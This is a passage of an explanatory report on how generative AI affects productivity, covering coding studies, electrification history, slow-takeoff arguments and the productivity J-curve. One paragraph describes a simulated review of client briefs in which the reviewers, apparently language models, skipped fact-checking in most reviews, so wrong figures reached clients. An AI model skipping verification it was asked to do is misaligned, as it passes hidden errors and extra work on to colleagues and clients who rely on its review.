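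The two studies also explain the growing gains differently. He and colleagues link them to how much each developer has used the tools, though they can't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues think the models matter more. Among people who started using Claude Code at launch, the gain shrank and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, which kept the same model, showed no such rise. If Demirer and colleagues are right, more practice won't do much to speed up the later steps until the tools can take on more of them.

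### Where the saved time goes in other offices

Few offices outside software keep such detailed records, and many claims about saved time come from consultancies' surveys. The Straits Times article *AI saves time but most companies waste the gain, study shows* reports on one such survey, in which Boston Consulting Group questioned nearly 12,000 workers in 14 countries and regions. More than 40% of regular AI users in non-managerial white-collar jobs said it saved them at least a full working day each week.

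That is weak evidence. A day a week is far more than the 1.3 hours of email time that workers given a Copilot licence in the randomised trial saved on average. Regular users of newer tools may save more, but the survey relies on their own guesses and did not measure what they produced, so it can't establish that companies waste the time. The consultancy also sells advice on how to reorganise work around AI, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI works and managers are failing to make use of it. Nearly half of the respondents said that they spent more time directing AI than doing the work itself, which may be perfectly efficient but makes it hard to say what counts as time saved.

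We have better evidence about where some of the saved time goes. In the Copilot trial, none of it seems to have gone into extra meetings. Some probably goes on breaks, as Suh and Oh found in Korea, and some on other tasks. It is harder to say how much goes into waiting for approvals, since a person whose contract is with the lawyers usually starts on something else, even though this doesn't get the contract signed any sooner.

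Some of the time one worker saves turns into work for another. If a worker uses a chatbot to write a client report in half an hour and sends it on with a wrong figure, a colleague may spend a day correcting it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures this effect in a simulated review of client briefs. When reviewers were wrongly told that only 3% of drafts contained an error, rather than the true 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. This saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Assuming each of these errors led to 600 minutes of later work, the average was 135 minutes per draft.

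The reviewers took their instructions from a prompt, so they were probably language models, and the 600 minutes is an assumption, but the calculation is still useful. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if an error took less than about an hour and a half to correct. That may be true of an error in an internal note, but it is unlikely for one in a client's accounts. The person who skips the check is also seldom the one who corrects the error, so an office that counts only the author's time will record a saving even when the organisation loses time overall.

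People are also more likely to write more than anyone needs when writing takes less time. A manager who used to get two versions of a proposal may now get six, all competent, and somebody has to read them before choosing one. The extra versions are worth having if the best of six is much better than the best of two. Otherwise, the office has used the time it saved to produce drafts that only give people more to read.

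Academic publishing has the same problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one researcher can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole round of reviews. This is his opinion, and he has no data on how often it happens. Reviewers can no longer take a long, polished paper as a sign of months of work. He expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, and proposes that reviewers largely ignore the quality of the writing. An office has a simpler remedy, since a manager can ask for a one-page document and read no more than that.

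## Why earlier technologies took decades and whether AI will too

The best-known evidence that reorganisation takes decades comes from the electrification of American factories. Paul David, an economist at Stanford, used this example in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. By 1900, about twenty years after Edison's first lamp and power station, only 3% of homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and David (1990) estimated that they took roughly another two decades to reach half. He remarked that 1900 was as long after Edison's breakthroughs as 1990 was after the first microprocessor.

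ChatGPT is about four years old. Four years after Edison's first power station opened, reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower had only just come onto the market, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. Belts connected it to metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and more belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the production steps. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was running, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

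Factory owners began by putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The shafts, belts and building layout stayed the same.

In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 such motors. Owners could stop one group while the others ran, and put machines for related operations in the same workshop. They typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest savings cut the total cost by less than 1%.

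The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. This was expensive because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to handle the group's average. Separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes where shafts had been in the way. In 1901, F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers.

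Without heavy overhead shafts, firms could also build lighter, single-storey factories, with materials moving in a line from one machine to the next. David and Wright date the switch to unit drive mainly to the 1920s, when firms were investing heavily in new plants (*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999). The table combines their figure for 1919 with Devine's for the other years.

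| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% to 14% in each of the first two decades and by 72% in the third. The surge began about 36 years after a factory first used an electric motor in 1883. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

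David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Replacing old factories that still worked didn't pay, and electricity from regional utilities became cheap only after 1914–17. They attribute only part of the surge to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories but had causes other than electrification.

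### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 Robert Solow, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth then slowed further. From 1988 to 1996, output per hour in American business grew by 0.83% a year, 2.25 percentage points less than from 1950 to 1972.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, considers three explanations for why measured productivity grew slowly as computers spread. The statistics might be missing the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the economy might be partway through a long transition. He prefers the third, because a general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which typically take decades to put in place. Computers also supplied only a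 small share of the services that American firms got from their durable equipment, about half a percent in 1979 and still less than 14% in 1990.

David also blames the kind of computer that firms bought. In the 1970s many began using machines designed for a single task, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these in the 1980s because they were more flexible. Employees produced better-looking documents and new kinds of reports, but a simple letter now involved style sheets, file servers and backups. Firms started with whatever they could introduce without rearranging anything, and many used their new computers mainly as terminals for the old mainframe. David admits that nobody had the data to judge whether this was a mistake.

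Chatbots are much the same. They are general tools that each worker can use alone, and most firms have begun by handing out licences. An agent that settles windscreen claims from start to finish is more like the specialised machines, and the insurer can't introduce one without deciding how the work should run.

Productivity growth had begun to recover by the time David was writing. It picked up after 1997 and reached about 2% a year, roughly 27 years after the first microprocessor. He was cautious about the recovery because it might have been temporary.

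### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the life of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the stages with legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better research tool with it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

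Narayanan argues that different things slow invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention slows because researchers tend to crowd into the same few ideas. Innovation is slow because a product has to be reliable, and a model that can do a task does not always do it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a twenty-step claim without error only 67% of the time (0.98^20). Diffusion then takes time because people have to learn the tool, and organisations, laws and social norms have to change.

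The stages also slow each other down. Narayanan thinks that AI has already learned most of what it can from text on the internet and now has to learn by doing. Developers find many of a product's faults only when people use it for real work, but firms hesitate to use it that way until the faults are gone. Self-driving cars went through this loop for decades. An AI agent in an insurance office needs to know how the adjusters there treat a late claim from a loyal customer, which no public text contains. The office has to try the agent on its own claims, see where it goes wrong, and change either the agent or the procedure.

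In September 2025 the two men answered critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that their forecast of slow effects rests on obstacles outside the models, which better models can't remove, and doesn't assume that models will stop improving. In their view, readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing had misunderstood the argument, and an impressive new model wouldn't be a reason to reject it. They also expect some gains to cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write more, each side has more to answer, and clients may be no better off.

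"AI as Normal Technology" disputes that AI is spreading unusually fast, because people can have access to a tool without using it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. That figure is now old, and one reader replied that most everyday questions don't need such models. Another reader thought the paper underestimated how fast AI is spreading and cited AI companies' revenue, but conceded that customers may pay for products they barely use.

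Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". That seems about right for use at work, where generative AI has spread about as fast as the personal computer did, but it seems to understate the effect on overall use, which grew much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply on recursive self-improvement is less convincing. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers this issue central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong, but they argue that a system can't overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design. That is true of a court's timetable or a regulator's approval, but some bottlenecks, such as checking code, are cognitive tasks that a better model might take over.

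In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a slow start on the S-curve is consistent with either a ten-year climb or a forty-year one.

### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about the models, but in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) he guesses that AI will add only half a percentage point to annual economic growth.

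One of Cowen's reasons is the cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up more and more of the economy. Suppose that half of all work is office work, where AI raises output per hour by 10% a year, and the other half is care work, where nothing changes. Overall productivity at first grows by 5% a year. If people keep buying the two in the same proportions, office work needs a shrinking share of the workforce. After ten years it employs 28% of workers, and overall productivity growth is down to 2.8%. After twenty years the figures are 13% and 1.3%. The slowdown is milder if people buy many more office services as they get cheaper. The slow sectors Cowen has in mind are government and universities, which he expects to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

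He also makes a version of the weak-link argument. Even if AI produces good drug ideas ten times as fast, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast the regulator can approve them. In July 2025 The Economist quoted him as saying that the weaknesses of everything else matter more as AI gets stronger (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). He named energy, regulation, data, human stupidity and sluggish institutions. Where AI works alongside people, he expects much of its extra intelligence to be wasted.

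His final argument is that American growth has seldom strayed far from 2% a year for long, through every major invention. He can't explain why, and a pattern without a known cause could break. But the 1920s support his argument. Total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing that decade, but by about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

Cowen does expect AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of one of his talks that repeats his earlier estimate: growth will rise only from about 2% to 2.5% because of "human bottlenecks".

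Half a point of extra growth a year would add up to an economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would be without AI, and 16% larger after thirty. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1% to 1.5% over a decade, so the two economists disagree by a factor of three to five, although both expect a slow takeoff.

### What holds firms back now

Executives told Axios in November 2026 that many firms had bought AI tools without working out what to do next. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a private dinner for heads of human resources. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the firm had gained. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows.

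In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Liability is a more specific obstacle. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Axios that banks worry about hackers and about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Any company that thinks it might be liable, he said, "is just stopping the activity".

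These are mostly remarks by people who sell advice on change, and companies list all sorts of risks in share filings. The Census Bureau's survey gives more solid evidence that many firms see no use for AI, and the Copilot trial gives more solid evidence that use depends heavily on the employer, even with the same licence.

Ordinary obstacles can add up. In the invented claims office, an AI agent settling a windscreen claim has to read the policy, check the repair invoice and make the payment. The policies are in one database, the invoices arrive as email attachments, and the payment program is thirty years old. Security staff must give the agent access to all three systems, programmers must connect them, lawyers must decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, and the compliance department must approve the new procedure. If each of these four jobs takes three months and has to wait for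 the one before, the agent settles its first claim after a year. A better model might shorten the programming by operating the old payment program through its screen, as a clerk does, but it wouldn't shorten the lawyers' work.

Incentives can stop a project that would pay for itself. Say an insurer's AI agent would save $20 on each of 10,000 claims a year but make ten wrong payments of $5,000 each. The insurer would save $200,000 and lose $50,000, for a net gain of $150,000. But the manager who approves the agent would have to explain the ten errors and might get no credit for the savings, so she has good reason to ask for another review first. A claims handler who finds she can do her work in half the time may also keep quiet if she expects to be given twice as many claims.

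Pressure from above may change how quickly companies adopt AI. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruitment firm, told Axios that some companies are replacing the 20% to 30% of their senior leaders who can't make the change to AI. He earns money when companies replace executives, so the figure needs independent support.

### How far the comparison carries

Some of the causes that delayed electrification hardly apply to AI.

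| Cause of delay | Factories and electricity | Offices and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Cheap power from utilities only after 1914–17 | A chatbot works at once on existing computers |
| Old capital | Sound buildings full of shafts and belts | Old software and scattered data, but no new buildings |
| Knowing what to change | Engineers still defended group drive in 1926 | Most firms are still finding out |
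| Rearranging work | New layouts, jobs and hiring standards | New procedures, jobs and approval rules |
| Rules | Utilities had to escape control by town governments | Unsettled liability for agents' errors |

The timing suggests that physical causes mattered a great deal. By 1901 manufacturers were already reporting gains of 20% to 30%, and by 1904 most observers expected individual motors to drive nearly all large machines. The surge in productivity came fifteen years later. Ignorance can't explain all of that delay, which David and Wright attribute mainly to old factories and expensive power.

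Old buildings can delay a change for decades. If factories last forty years and owners replace one in forty each year, only half will have the best design after twenty years, even if every new factory uses it. If office software lasts ten years, half of it is new after five. Both lifetimes are assumptions, but firms surely replace software sooner than buildings.

This difference may matter less than it seems, because computers needed no new buildings either, and the gains still took more than a quarter of a century to appear. Firms did have to buy the machines, which for much of that time were far weaker than later ones. But the experience suggests that changing how people work can take decades even without new construction.

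A comparison of growth rates also puts AI ahead of electricity, at about twice the speed. The electric share of factory power rose from just under 5% to 78% in thirty years. In the logistic formula that gives r ≈ 0.14, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, rather than the share of firms that use it at all. In the United States that share of hours rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026. If the rise took between a year and a half and two years, r is between 0.23 and 0.30, and the same climb would take 15 to 19 years. This assumes that people will eventually use AI in every working hour, but a ceiling of half of working hours makes little difference to the time.

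Firms that adopt later may move faster. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to British firms being able to copy a finished technology without repeating the Americans' mistakes. Similarly, in 2030 a small insurer may be able to buy a claims procedure that a large one spent five years working out. But Britain gained less from its electric motors. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5% in America in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest this was partly because American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily.

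These historical comparisons are not a forecast. David and Wright noticed that computers had spread at almost exactly the same rate as electric motors had between 1899 and 1914, but they warned readers not to predict the future from the match, which was probably a coincidence. How a technology spreads depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

Two past cases are too few to predict how long AI's benefits will take to appear. If the lags for electricity, computers and AI were three random draws from the same range, AI's would have a one-in-three chance of being the shortest. The true chance is probably higher, because economists chose electricity and computers as examples for their long lags.

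### What would count against the thesis

One reader of AI as Normal Technology asks what could refute its thesis if a normal technology can spread either slowly or quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor make this hard to answer. They describe their central claim as weak, almost a tautology to those who share their assumptions, and call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". They predict that 2027 will look much like 2025, but decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045.

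Their economic claim that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion can be tested. If use keeps growing at its recent pace, Americans will be using AI in 14% to 18% of their working hours by mid-2030. A figure above 50% would mean the pace had more than doubled. If output per hour in offices outside the software industry had also risen sharply by then, the claim that these effects take decades would be very hard to defend. High use without a rise in output per hour would fit the thesis well.

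A sharper test would be to study firms that change only the model. If an insurer keeps its old procedures and gets much more done each time it switches to a better model, then reorganisation matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor think. The GitHub study partly supports both views. Coding activity rose sharply after a better model came out, but across all the AI tools, releases rose far less than coding, as would happen if a later step were a bottleneck.

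Narayanan and Kapoor are also building a system to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform a given field. They accept that crossing such a threshold would be a much harder test of their thesis. Once agents can reliably do a job, the lag can be measured directly as the time until most employers reorganise around them. If that took two years in several industries, it would count heavily against the thesis, while fifteen years would support it.

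Cowen's forecast is more precise but no easier to check. Assuming annual growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average, it would take about 36 years of data to distinguish a half-point rise from chance. A much larger effect would show up sooner, and several consecutive years of 5% growth would be enough to prove him wrong.

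## Why measured productivity can fall before it rises

A firm that reorganises around a new technology pays for the work before it sees any benefit. Official statistics record the cost but often miss what the firm gets in return, so productivity can appear to fall even when the reorganisation is going well. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) model this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They had in mind the AI of the time, which mostly made predictions from data, but the model applies to any general-purpose technology.

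Measured productivity can fall before it rises because the national accounts don't count work such as redesigning a procedure as investment. If an insurer buys a computer, statisticians count it as investment and add it to the country's capital. If the insurer pays five claims handlers to spend a year redesigning the claims procedure, the accounts show five salaries and fewer claims handled. The new procedure may last longer than the computer and be worth more, but nobody records it as an asset. When it later helps the office handle more claims, statisticians see more output from the same recorded staff and equipment, and count the increase as higher productivity.

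### The formula

The standard way to measure growth in total factor productivity is to take the growth of output and subtract the part that comes from more labour and more capital. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues add the investment and the capital that the statistics miss, and derive the size of the error:

g* − g = Σ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (g(Iⱼ) − g(K))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g* | True growth of total factor productivity |
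| g | Growth that the standard method gives |
| j | A kind of capital, such as software; Σ adds up the error over all kinds |
| zⱼ | Purchase price of one unit of that capital |
| λⱼ | Value of that unit to the firm once it is installed and working |
| Iⱼ | Number of units that firms buy in a year |
| Y | Measured output, so zⱼIⱼ/Y is the share of output that goes on this capital |
| g(Iⱼ) | Growth rate of investment in this capital |
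| g(K) | Growth rate of the capital stock |

Suppose a firm has to spend two dollars on training and new procedures for every dollar of software. If the extra spending is worth what it cost, a dollar of installed software is worth three dollars to the firm. Then λ/z is 3, and λ/z − 1 is 2, the number of dollars of hidden investment for each recorded dollar.

Suppose spending on software is 2% of output and grows by 20% a year, while the capital stock grows by 5%. The error is 2 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.006, so the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. Suppose that spending growth later slows to 2% a year, while the capital stock grows by 8% because of the earlier investment. The error is then 2 × 0.02 × (−0.06) = −0.0024, so the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.24 percentage points a year.

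If hidden investment and the capital it builds grow at the same rate, the error in measured productivity growth disappears, because the statistics miss as much growth in inputs as in output. The J-curve therefore can't explain slow productivity growth at a firm that spends the same amount on training every year.

### A firm that redesigns its work for two years

A hypothetical firm has 100 staff, who together produce 100 units a year. For two years it moves five of them to redesigning the work, so measured output falls to 95 units a year. In the third year they return to their usual jobs, and output rises to 108. The corrected columns also count the redesign as output, valued at its cost.

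| Year | Measured output | Change | Corrected output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 95 | −5% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 108 | +13.7% | 108 | +8% |
| 4 | 108 | 0% | 108 | 0% |

The number of staff never changes, so these are also the changes in output per worker. The corrected figures show no fall and a smaller rise in year three.

Total factor productivity rises even less, because the corrected figures count the redesign, which cost 10 units, as an input. If the firm needs a 10% return on that and the new procedures lose 15% of their value each year, using them costs 2.5 units a year. Inputs rise from 100 to 102.5, so corrected total factor productivity rises by 5.4% (108/102.5), compared with 13.7% in the official figures.

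The firm gives up 10 units of output in the first two years and gains 8 a year afterwards. It recovers the loss after another year and a quarter, three months into year four. With interest at 10%, it breaks even around the middle of that year. A manager who judged the project after two years would see only the loss.

In the national figures the same pattern is shallower and takes longer, because firms reorganise at different times, just as factory owners installed electric motors in different years. If a tenth of firms start such a project each year, national output is 0.5% below its starting level in the first year and 1% below in the second. It passes the starting level in the fourth year but doesn't reach the full 8% gain until the twelfth. A dip of 1% would be easy to miss among ordinary economic fluctuations.

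### How deep the dip is

The best evidence of a dip comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to ask plant managers about their use of AI in 2021, before ChatGPT. The questions covered technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots, and uses such as quality control and sales forecasting. The compulsory survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used AI, according to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

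Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive. Total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of extra AI use, after the economists controlled for plant size, age, industry, equipment, other digital technology, management practices and share of graduates. They suspected that the true loss was larger, because better-run plants tend to adopt new technology sooner, which should make AI look more helpful than it is.

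To better estimate how AI use affects productivity, McElheran and colleagues needed a factor that affects how much AI a plant uses but does not otherwise affect its productivity. They chose whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using it, as about 12% did. When they used only the differences in AI use that this answer explains, the estimated productivity loss rose to 44%. They believe this estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, not to AI users in general.

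Even for those plants, 44% is hard to believe. Plants that did not report the barrier used only slightly more AI than those that did, apparently by about 0.08 standard deviations. The method divides the productivity difference between the two groups by this difference in AI use, which multiplies it roughly twelvefold. A loss of 44% therefore implies that the plants not reporting the barrier were about 5% less productive than the others. If part of that 5% has another cause, such as managers who don't notice what their plant lacks, the estimate is much too high. An earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The economists also claimed "causal evidence" in that version, but in the later one they write that they are not aiming for definitive causal estimates.

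The study is more convincing on what happens inside a plant. Plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. These changes suggest that the measured fall in productivity partly reflects real disruption, not just an asset missing from the accounts. Productivity fell most at older plants. Many of them stopped following established management practices, such as tracking production targets, which explains about half of their loss. Young firms did better, particularly start-ups that planned to grow.

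Productivity may well dip less in an office than in a factory. An algorithm that tests new settings on a production line can spoil goods, while a claims handler can ignore a bad AI draft and write the letter herself. But an insurer that replaces its whole claims procedure will probably need staff to run the old one alongside the new one for a while.

### Profits at large companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) looked for a J-curve in profits. The researchers collected everything that 510 large American companies wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025, and had a language model score each company's use from 1 (none) to 5 (deep integration). By 2025, 11% had reached the top score. The table shows how net profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) at companies with higher scores differed from the margin at companies with a score of 1. The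 comparison adjusts for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

| Use of AI | All companies | Outside technology | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.1 points | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Pilot projects | −1.7 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| Used in production | +2.8 | +2.4 | +4.3 |
| Deep integration | +5.7 | +12.6 | +5.0 |

For all companies together, only the gain at deep integration is statistically significant. Technology companies had no dip during pilot projects, but other companies had a significant one, equivalent to $27 million in lost profit for a company with $1 billion in revenue. The dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year. The gain of 12.6 points at deep integration is based on just 19 companies.

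The scores also measure how deeply a company uses AI, not how long it has used it, so the study can't show how long a dip lasts. Yu and his colleagues stress that their results are not causal, since profitable companies can afford more AI. They found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee, so if deep use of AI does raise profits, it probably does so by cutting other costs or supporting higher prices.

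### When the gains arrive

In the factory data, plants and firms that adopted AI early went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%.

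McElheran and her colleagues can't say when a typical plant makes up its initial loss, because they don't know the year each plant adopted AI and their data end in 2022. If the 2% is the total over four years, a plant gains roughly half a percentage point a year on its rivals and would make up a loss of 1.33% in under three years. A plant that had lost 44% would need more than a century. This rough calculation mixes different groups of plants and two measures of productivity, and it probably overstates AI's benefits because the growth figures leave out plants that closed.

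In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) find larger gains over a longer period. They measure a firm's investment in AI by its share of workers with AI skills, from machine learning to today's agents. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that from 2018 to 2024, firms where that share rose by one standard deviation more had 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more in total factor productivity, or about one extra point a year. AI investment had no such link with productivity in the previous decade.

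Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organisation capital, meaning lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm efficiently. From job descriptions, they found that 58% of AI jobs create it, compared with 31% of other jobs. The gains came from the AI jobs that create organisation capital. Babina explains in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains were especially strong at firms that began with little of it. This agrees with the factory study, in which the plants with the most established routines lost the most.

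A decade without gains followed by six years with them fits the J-curve, although the same pattern would appear if AI had simply become much better around 2018. The result also seems to conflict with that of Yu and his colleagues, who found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, which is practically the same measure as sales per worker. This may be because Babina and her colleagues followed growth over six years, while Yu and his colleagues mainly compared AI use and revenue in the same year. Hiring AI specialists is also a much larger commitment than mentioning AI in an annual report or buying chatbot licences for an office.

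### Measuring capital that nobody records

To apply the formula to a whole economy, economists need an estimate of λ/z, the value of a dollar of installed capital. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the excess should reflect assets missing from its accounts. In their 2018 estimates, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of market value, depending on what else they controlled for. An earlier study of computers, which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, found as much as $11.80 of market value per dollar of computers, with a wide margin of error.

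In a later version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Most of this came from software. They found the effect of AI was still small but growing.

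*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated annual productivity growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points, in 2019. Software alone accounted for up to 1.4 points. The error was much smaller in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that firms there rely on software that American companies develop, and that firms in Japan and continental Europe avoid expensive reorganisations.

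The American curve had not started to rise by 2020, because new unmeasured investment kept outweighing the returns on earlier investment. Britain's curve for organisational capital was closer to a full J, with growth understated by up to 0.8 percentage points and then overstated after 2018.

These estimates infer hidden capital from share prices, so they can be wrong when investors pay more for a company because it faces little competition or because they are too optimistic. Yu and his colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rebrand as NewBird AI. The method would treat that jump as hidden capital. American technology shares were expensive in 2019, so some of the 1.6 points may reflect investors' optimism.

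### Telling an investment from a mistake

The J-curve can be used to explain away almost any productivity result. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a typical example, suggests that "we may be on the descending portion of a productivity J-curve". That may be true, but a believer can attribute a fall in productivity to firms' investment, and flat productivity to investment and returns cancelling out. For the first few years, an investment that will never pay off looks the same as one that will.

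If the invented firm's redesign fails and output in year three only returns to 100, the corrected figures for years one and two should be 95, the same as the measured figures, because the five staff produced nothing of value. So nobody can know whether corrected output in year one was 95 or 100 until the results come in. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues deal with this by assuming that hidden assets are, on average, worth what firms expect to pay for them. That is reasonable for experienced investors in a familiar technology, but less so for firms that bought AI tools because their competitors had.

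Bounfour and his colleagues found that investors in some countries seemed to value a dollar of software or research at less than a dollar, which would mean that firms had wasted part of the money. The researchers treated these results as "anomalies" and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that their conclusions also hold if they assume no hidden investment in those cases, but neither approach allows for an investment that is worth less than it cost.

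Well before year three, a firm can look for several signs that a productivity gain will follow. The simplest is whether it is investing at all. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues find that the typical American firm has added little capital as it adopts AI, which suggests that it mostly rents the technology. A firm that rents may still be making hidden investments by training staff and redesigning procedures. But if an insurer has bought licences and nobody has spent time on training or redesign, no gain will follow, and the J-curve doesn't explain its disappointing results.

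The first teams to change should recover before the rest have started. If the insurer moves 20 handlers to the new procedure in January and another 20 in July, the January team should be closing more claims by the following winter than it did before the change. The July team's output should fall less, because it can use what the January team learned. If output falls equally in both teams and neither recovers, the insurer will have found this out by disrupting 40 handlers instead of 100. Choosing the order by lottery would make the comparison much more reliable.

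Unfinished work is another useful sign. Half-processed claims normally pile up while people learn a new procedure, as half-finished goods did in the factories, but the backlog should shrink within months. Lost routines are more worrying. When an older plant stops tracking its production targets, the loss brings no later benefit and lasts until someone restores or replaces the routine.

The firm should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. In the example, it gives up 10 units of output for the redesign. To recover that within five years of the staff's return, ignoring interest, it has to produce at least two units a year more than it did before. If output in year three is below 102 and isn't clearly rising, the project has missed its target, even if its managers still expect gains in the long run.

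The formula limits how much of an economy-wide slowdown the J-curve can explain. Suppose that spending on AI is 1% of output and grows by 40% a year, while the capital stock grows by 5%. To lower measured productivity growth by a full percentage point, firms would have to make almost three dollars of hidden investment for each recorded dollar (0.01/(0.01 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9). If surveys of training and redesign found only 50 cents, the J-curve would explain less than 0.2 points. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues made a similar calculation for 2017 and found that hidden investment in AI would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded amount to account for the whole slowdown in American productivity growth. They thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for the years before, when firms spent much less on AI.

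The formula also implies that measured productivity growth should rise above the true rate once growth in AI spending slows. As long as that spending grows faster than the capital stock, defenders of the J-curve can say that the returns are still to come, as they could about American software for decades. But spending can't outgrow the capital stock forever, and if measured productivity growth doesn't rise above the true rate after the slowdown, much of the hidden capital never existed.

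## What company and national figures show so far

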